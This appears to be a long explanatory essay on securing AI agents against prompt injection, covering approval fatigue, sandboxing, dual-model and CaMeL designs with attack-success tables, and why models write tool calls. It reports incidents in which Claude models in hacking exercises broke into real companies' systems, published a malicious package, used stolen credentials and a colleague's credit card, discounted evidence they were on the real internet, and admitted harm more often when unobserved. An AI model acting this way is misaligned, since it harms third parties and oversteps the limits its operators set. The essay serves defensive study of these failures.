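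Hyrax describes an Anthropic test in which testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate didn't fall as sessions went on.

Anthropic was making the classifier the default for many users, so it had a stake in this result. Testers may also be less careful than people protecting their own files, and shell commands are hard to judge at a glance. But the decline within a session is consistent with fatigue, and these caveats don't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 14% and 89%. The classifier still missed 116 commands, and an attacker who could practise against it would probably find more that it misses.

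Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they don't approve everything automatically. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than for safety reasons. Even so, a few requests about important decisions are likely to get more attention than a stream of small ones.

In the email example, a user who had just approved fifty requests to open messages might approve a request to run `forward_mailbox` without reading it. The user would be much more likely to notice a rare request phrased plainly as "Send all 8,214 messages to an address you have never used?" The framework should generate this description from the actual arguments, because a description written by the model could repeat whatever the attacker wanted the user to believe.

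### Limiting what the tool can do

A sandbox limits the effects of a call that has passed every earlier check. Adam and colleagues explain that running an agent in a container or virtual machine, isolated from the rest of the computer, prevents destructive effects but also confines useful ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

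A sandbox around a whole tool server allows more useful work, but it usually applies the same policy to every task. Adam and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to copy a configuration file into a new project and later to publish the project. The file contains a private key, so the two calls together leak it, although each looks reasonable by itself. The researchers saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku. A ban on network access would have protected the key, but it would also have stopped the agent from publishing the project.

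One proposal puts small sandboxes inside each tool, around every operation that writes a file or uses the network. The client sends the limits for the current task with each call, and an analysis of the tool's code checks that its developers haven't left any of these operations unprotected. The design is promising but at an early stage. The researchers tried a prototype on one real tool server, and developers would have to modify their tools to use it.

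An ordinary sandbox around the assistant's computer would not stop the forwarding, because the mail provider carries it out outside that computer. A limit enforced by the mail tool would stop it if the client had sent "no outgoing mail" with the request.

Developers can also make operations reversible. Deleted messages can stay in a bin for a month, and outgoing mail can wait ten minutes. Forwarding a whole mailbox might take effect only after a day, with a notice to the user in the meantime. These measures cause little inconvenience for actions that are rarely urgent. They help only if somebody notices the problem in time, and nobody can get messages back once an attacker has them.

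### Separating the reader from the actor

An email account has all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta", because it holds private messages, accepts text from anyone and can send mail. Removing any one part stops an attacker from stealing private data but doesn't prevent other damage. For example, an agent that can't communicate with outsiders can still delete files.

Removing `send_email` and `forward_mailbox` may not stop the agent from sending data to outsiders. As Willison explained in 2023, a model's answer can include an image whose web address contains private text. The user's program sends that text to the attacker's server when it loads the image. Software that displays the summary should therefore load images only from approved addresses and restrict links too.

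Willison's dual-model proposal keeps the ability to act but separates it from the reading. A "privileged" model can call tools but never sees untrusted text, and a "quarantined" model reads the text but has no tools. Ordinary software, the controller, passes material between them. A request for a summary goes like this:

1. The privileged model receives only the user's request, and writes a call to fetch the latest email.
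2. The controller stores the email as `$VAR1` and gives the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller sends the email to the quarantined model and stores the reply as `$VAR2`.
4. The privileged model asks to display `$VAR2`, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

Whether the quarantined model copies the forwarding call or tries to follow the email's instructions, it produces only text in a variable, which the controller doesn't search for calls. The privileged model never reads that text, with one exception. Willison allows it to read an answer from a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is one of them.

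He also calls the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model defeats it. The summary could also trick the user into pasting private data into a website.

### CaMeL and its successors

Another weakness of the proposal is that an attacker can change a tool's argument without changing which tool runs. Suppose the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. The privileged model makes a sound plan, but the address comes from the quarantined model, so an instruction hidden in the email can replace it with the attacker's.

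Google DeepMind designed CaMeL (2025) to close this gap. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and a special interpreter runs the program and tracks every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a successor, explains that each value has labels for where it came from and who may read it. An address extracted from an untrusted email is also untrusted. Before the interpreter runs `send_email`, it checks a rule, for example that the recipient must be someone the user trusts. If the address fails the check, the interpreter asks the user.

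Someone has to write and maintain these rules. This worries Willison, who still finds security policies difficult after two decades in the field. Every exception also brings back approval fatigue. The labels can also miss indirect influence. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which part of a program doesn't run, so CaMeL never adds the label it should.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. They adapted AgentDojo for several agents. For each model and design, they ran 949 tasks containing injections. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

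| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

All the attacks that still worked against CaMeL exploited the boundary between agents. One agent put untrusted text into its instructions to another, and the second agent treated the whole message as coming from its user. The office assistant could fail this way if it passed its summary to a separate agent to send to a colleague. If the summary still contained a request to forward the mailbox, the second agent's planner would receive that request as part of a trusted instruction.

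Multi-CaMeL gives agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving planner can't see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

This protection makes agents less useful. On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark for teams of agents, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the rate fell by 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by only 0.85 points for those two models.

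For the strongest models, CaMeL's drawbacks seem to outweigh its benefits in this test, because the attacks it prevents hardly ever worked on them anyway. But these attacks were fixed, and Gray Swan's stronger automated attacker showed that a model can resist fixed attacks and still be vulnerable to an attacker that improves through repeated attempts. The 0.0% doesn't show how multi-CaMeL would do against such an attacker. Its design is a better argument for it, since the planner can't follow instructions it never receives, however persuasive they are. The researchers also ran CaMeL without its rules about data, so the test doesn't show how well those rules prevent the substitution of Bob's address.

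### When an agent has to act on what it reads

One objection is that agents often can't plan without reading. A programmer's agent must read an error message before choosing a fix, and a user may want the assistant to do whatever a colleague requests by email. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) accept that designs like CaMeL are fundamentally limited when the untrusted material itself specifies the necessary actions.

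They reply that many tasks are more predictable than they seem. They studied agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such agents normally choose each action after seeing the result of the last one. In their system, a planner instead writes a complete program in advance, with branches for what might appear. A quarantined model looks at the screen and answers questions such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the program uses the answer to select a branch.

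Such plans contained an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the design kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models, although it improved some smaller open models by up to 19%. An attacker can also choose which branch the agent follows. In one of the researchers' attacks, a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement made the agent click through to a malicious site. Rules about data do little to prevent this, because the same click can close a banner or open an attacker's page.

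This check works best when the user can say in advance which actions are acceptable. If the user asks the assistant to add the tasks in a colleague's email to a to-do list, the action is fixed and only the entries come from the email. An attacker could add false entries but couldn't forward the mailbox. If the user says "Do whatever this email asks", the system has to either let the email's author choose among actions or show the user the proposed action and wait for approval.

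An agent that is free to take any action suggested by what it reads can't have the same guarantee. As Willison reports, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* said general-purpose agents were unlikely to provide reliable safety guarantees while both agents and defences relied on the language models of the time. Models have become much harder to fool since 2025, but the results from Gray Swan's stronger attacker give no reason to think that training alone has changed this. Summarising an email doesn't require that freedom, so the office assistant can lose the ability to send or forward mail for that request and still give the user the summary.

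## What a written call shows about the model that wrote it

Taking a tool away limits the damage a model can do, whatever made it write the call. But to decide whether to give the tool back, a developer needs to know what the call shows about the model.

The Koog agent's call to `read_dir`, which it wrote when its software had asked for a summary, is worth comparing with a call from a cybersecurity exercise that Anthropic described in September 2026. Claude Mythos 5 was trying to get into the computer it had to attack by publishing a package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python packages. It needed an account to publish the package and an email address to open the account, so it tried to sign up with one email provider after another.

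### A call as a likely continuation

Bölük objects to the word "decided" on the grounds that a model only predicts tokens, and that turns, roles and calls are only delimiters among those tokens. If both premises are true, nothing in the loop chooses to act.

This description suits the `read_dir` call, which we can explain from the hundred messages before it without supposing that it had a purpose. It is equally true of the email sign-ups, but it doesn't explain why the model tried another provider when one refused. We can still ask that, just as we can ask why a chess program moved its bishop even though its processor only does arithmetic.

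The sampler draws from probabilities that the network has already computed, so any decision to call a tool would have to happen in that computation. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for such a decision in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* They built pairs of coding requests that differed in a single verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept the pairs in which Qwen3-8B began its reply to the first with a call and to the second with prose. They averaged the difference between the model's hidden states at one layer, just before the reply. The model always began a call when they added this average to its hidden states for the "discuss" requests, and never did when they subtracted it from those for the "write" requests.

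The same adjustment had a weaker effect in long sessions with 16 to 43 tools. Adding it turned 70% of text replies into calls, and subtracting it removed 36.7% of calls, while a random change of the same size switched at most 1.5%. The model therefore has something like an internal switch, and it is fair to say it "decided" to make a call if that means only that the network selects between calling and answering. This doesn't show that the model has goals, since a thermostat has a switch too.

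The experiments suggest another explanation for calls like `read_dir`. With a full agent prompt, Qwen3-8B's average probability of starting a tool call was 85% for a neutrally worded coding task and 0.4% for a request to analyse the task. When the prompt contained only the instructions for formatting a call, the probability was close to 100% for both. Gong and colleagues conclude that these instructions make calling the default for anything that looks like a task, and that a request for analysis suppresses this default. When they disabled five of the internal features that suppress calling, the model called a tool on 25.5% of the requests for analysis.

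When a model writes a call instead of a summary, the request may therefore have failed to suppress a default. Nobody has tested this on compaction. In a template like Qwen's, Domanskii's empty tool list would also have removed the format instructions, so the default would have had to come from the history or from training.

### A call as part of a role

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) offers a way to talk about goals without attributing them to the model. A model learns to continue human text. When a prompt sets up a dialogue and describes one of the speakers, the most plausible continuation is what such a speaker would say. Any beliefs and aims in the replies therefore belong to a character, and the underlying model has none of its own.

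The model can continue the same conversation as different characters. For example, if a chatbot playing 20 questions reveals the object it was "thinking of" and the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers.

The email sign-ups fit this account well. The prompt cast Mythos 5 as a contestant in a hacking exercise, and a determined contestant would try another provider. The `read_dir` call fits less well, because a software developer asked for a summary would normally write one. Describing the character as an agent that answers everything with a tool call would only restate the pattern in the transcript.

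A dispatcher runs a tool call whatever character the model is playing, so a call written in role-play can still lose a user real money. Shanahan and colleagues, who describe language models as playing roles, accept that such calls have real effects. They write that once role-play can affect the world through tools such as email, the distinction between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot". The role-play account is useful for predicting calls, since a change of character should change them, but it doesn't make them any safer.

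They were also writing about base models, and conceded that reinforcement learning might blur the line between model and character. They still found it useful to describe fine-tuned models as role-playing, because taking such a model's apparent wish to survive literally is no less a mistake than it is with a base model. That argument is convincing for what models say about themselves, but less so for tool calls, because training may have rewarded the calls for their results, whatever character wrote them.

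### A call trained for its effects

The argument that some calls are actions goes like this:

1. Reinforcement learning makes calls more likely if their results earned a reward, so the model comes to write calls partly because of their past effects.
2. Behaviour selected for its effects tends to go on producing them, even when something gets in the way.
3. That tendency is what makes an action matter for safety, whether or not the model has intentions or experiences.

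Mythos 5 behaved as this argument predicts. When providers asked for a phone number, it looked for a free one, then for money to buy one, and finally found a disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. The `read_dir` call is harder to explain, because reading a directory would not have produced a summary even if the tool had existed. A defender of the argument can say that training the model to achieve effects rewarded calls in general, and that it made this useless call out of habit rather than to achieve an effect.

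Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a stricter test, under which a system is, roughly, an agent if it would behave differently were its actions to have different effects. A mouse that goes right because the cheese is usually there would go left if it learned that the cheese had been moved to the left. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

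This test creates a problem for the argument. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned by reinforcement generally isn't an agent once training is over, because it no longer adapts. Only the policy and its training process together would pass. But a language model can read that a tool has changed and write different calls without any change to its weights. Whether a given model does this has to be tested by experiment.

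The premise about training also needs more evidence. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows which stage of training builds the mechanism for using tools. Reinforcement learning may mostly strengthen a mechanism that was already there.

### Changing the facts and watching the calls

These descriptions can all be partly true of the same call, but they lead us to expect different behavior when a tester changes the situation.

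| What the tester changes | A call written by habit | A call that depends on its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the tools are live | Continues after the model reads that the tool is gone | Stops, or gives way to a tool that works |
| The consequences | Stays the same when the result becomes useless or harmful | Changes with the result |
| A correction | Returns after a few turns in much the same form | Stops for good, or the model finds another route to the same result |

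In the last row, both stopping for good and finding another route show sensitivity to effects, but only stopping for good is reassuring. Domanskii's empty tool list was a crude version of the first row's test, and the model still called `read_dir`. This suggests habit, though it is only one trial.

Asking the model why it wrote a call is much less reliable. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read a model's hidden states before it had written any reasoning and predict whether it would call a tool. With two models and two benchmarks, the probes ranked a case with a call above a case without one more than 90% of the time. Pushing the hidden states towards or away from a call reversed between 11% and 79% of the choices at the strongest settings.

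One user in the test data wrote "play baby Shark" when the only available tool was for setting the volume. Normally the model replied that it couldn't play the song. When the researchers pushed it towards a call, it wrote that the request was about playing music but that the volume tool might be the function for that, and it set the volume to 100. The push had caused the call, but the model's written reasoning described it as a way to meet the user's request.

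A model may also have the right information and not use it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gpt-oss-20b moved through a small maze. In three failures the researchers examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path, yet chose to walk into it. Its preferred move usually settled about halfway through the reasoning, some 500 tokens before the text committed to it. The text still mattered, because inserting reasoning from another decision could change the move. Written reasons are therefore evidence about a call, but a tester learns more by changing the facts the model is given and counting what it does over many runs.

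### Claude models on real systems

Anthropic's assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems. All took place in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to get into a target computer and find a piece of secret text. A configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet, although their prompts described a simulation with no internet access. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models could attack.

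| Model | How its reasoning described the outside systems | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | Published a malicious package, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the whole internet | Broke into one outside system, then recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Downloaded and altered a company's user records |
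| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Tried eight times to abandon the task, but also entered an outside system and read personal information |

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. When it found that PyPI's registration page had bot protection, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet", but in the next step it concluded that it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) also reports that the model took the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as a sign that someone had staged the systems. When 15 outside systems installed its package, it treated them as scripted parts of the exercise.

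Anthropic later showed the tool results to separate copies of Mythos 5, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged evidence that the systems were real in about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise this evidence, but interpreted it differently during the task.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models apparently believed what the prompts had told them. In September it withdrew that judgement, saying it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now found biased reasoning, meaning interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, meaning a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

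Both faults can occur without concealment, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the exercise. But Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more often when it was told that its operators wouldn't see the answer (27% against 13%). Anthropic treats this as a sign of bias rather than deliberate deception.

To find out what the calls depended on, Anthropic edited the transcripts and reran the models from the same points. When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package, the share of runs in which the model said the internet was real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, much as before. It stopped uploading the package by that route only when a line explicitly stated that the host was on the public internet, though it still looked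 for a simulated route in 22% of those runs.

A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when three turns had passed since the reminder. The continuation account would predict this, since the model's recent activity made it more likely to return to the old pattern. But continuation alone doesn't explain why the model searched for phone numbers and money, or why it gave up one route when it learned for certain that the target was real. The model took the effects of its sign-up calls into account, but it weighed them badly.

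Opus 4.7's behavior depended on different information. It already described its target as real, and adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. It engaged with the company's system in 67% of runs with the record and 69% without it. A notice on the system forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. A test that varied only how real the system looked would not have shown these two effects.

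### Does believing in a simulation excuse a call?

The models had received false information from the people they worked for, which excuses some of what they did. A person who crashes a plane in a flight simulator has harmed nobody, and people who set up an exercise are responsible for what they say about it. Anthropic itself thinks clear limits in the prompt would probably have kept the models off the internet.

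But the excuse applies only if the model believed it, and it weakens as evidence accumulates. Opus 4.7 can't use it, because it knew its target was real. Each time Anthropic asked who had authorised the attack, it acknowledged that it had no permission. The internal research model has a better case, since it tested whether the internet was real and some of the results were ambiguous. It still read the evidence selectively, and in reruns from the point where it recognised a real company, it stopped only 5.5% of the time.

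A small remaining doubt also matters when the possible harm is large. In one rerun, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. If $p$ is that chance, $H$ the harm to a real target and $C$ the cost of stopping, then carrying on is reasonable only if

$$p\,H < C, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad H < \frac{C}{p}$$

At 5%, carrying on would be justified only if the harm were less than 20 times as bad as the loss from stopping. Stopping would have left an exercise unsolved, while carrying on risked a break-in at a real company. When the questioner pointed out the risk, the model lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less and carried on.

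A model that thinks being in a simulation gives it permission to act is dangerous even when it is right about being in one. Anthropic trains its models largely in simulated environments, and suggests that this may bias them towards thinking they are in one when they are unsure. In one training task, Mythos 5 used a colleague's credit card without clear permission, on the grounds that it was in a sandbox anyway. Nobody lost money, but a model that can't reliably tell a sandbox from a real environment could do the same with a real card.

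Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet, so a mistaken connection does not explain every case.

### Four counts instead of one

After these incidents, Anthropic built a simulated exercise to see how often its models would behave the same way. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. None of these runs harmed anyone, so counting only actual harm would give all three models a score of zero. But reporting only the 82% could make readers think Mythos 5 had attacked 123 real targets.

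Tests and incident reports should therefore give four numbers:

- **Calls written**, from the model's raw output
- **Calls extracted**, from the parser's log
- **Calls run**, from the dispatcher's log
- **Effects**, from the systems that the calls reached

The model's own account can't replace any of these, since a model may report success when no tool has run. Reports should also include the prompt's description of the model's situation and count quoted examples separately from requests.

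Suppose a company tests three versions of the office assistant, giving each 1,000 emails to summarise. Each email contains a hidden request to send private messages to a stranger, so the right number of `send_email` calls is zero. These invented results count the trials in which each thing happened at least once:

| Trials with at least one | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
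| Call written by the model | 120 | 30 | 0 |
| Call extracted from the model's reply | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Call run | 4 | 28 | 6 |
| Private message delivered to the stranger | 1 | 25 | 6 |

A ranks worst on calls written but best on messages delivered. C is perfect on the first measure, and B is worst on the second. A's model is easy to fool, but its parser misses most of the calls and its dispatcher rejects nearly all the rest. B's model is four times as resistant, but its software runs almost every call the model writes.

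In C, the dispatcher ran six calls that the model never wrote, as Amazon's harness could before its fix, so retraining the model would not help. The model's score of zero doesn't prove that it never writes such calls, because a model that writes one per 1,000 trials on average would still have about a 37% chance of writing none during the test.

Anthropic estimates that the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which reviews calls before they run, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the internal model's. Those denials would have reduced the number of calls that ran, but each denied call would still have shown that the model was willing to make it.

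This matters when a company reuses a model. A company that knew only that A delivered one message might put A's model into B's software. The model wrote a call in 120 trials. If those calls got through at B's rate of 25 in 30, the software would deliver about 100 messages.
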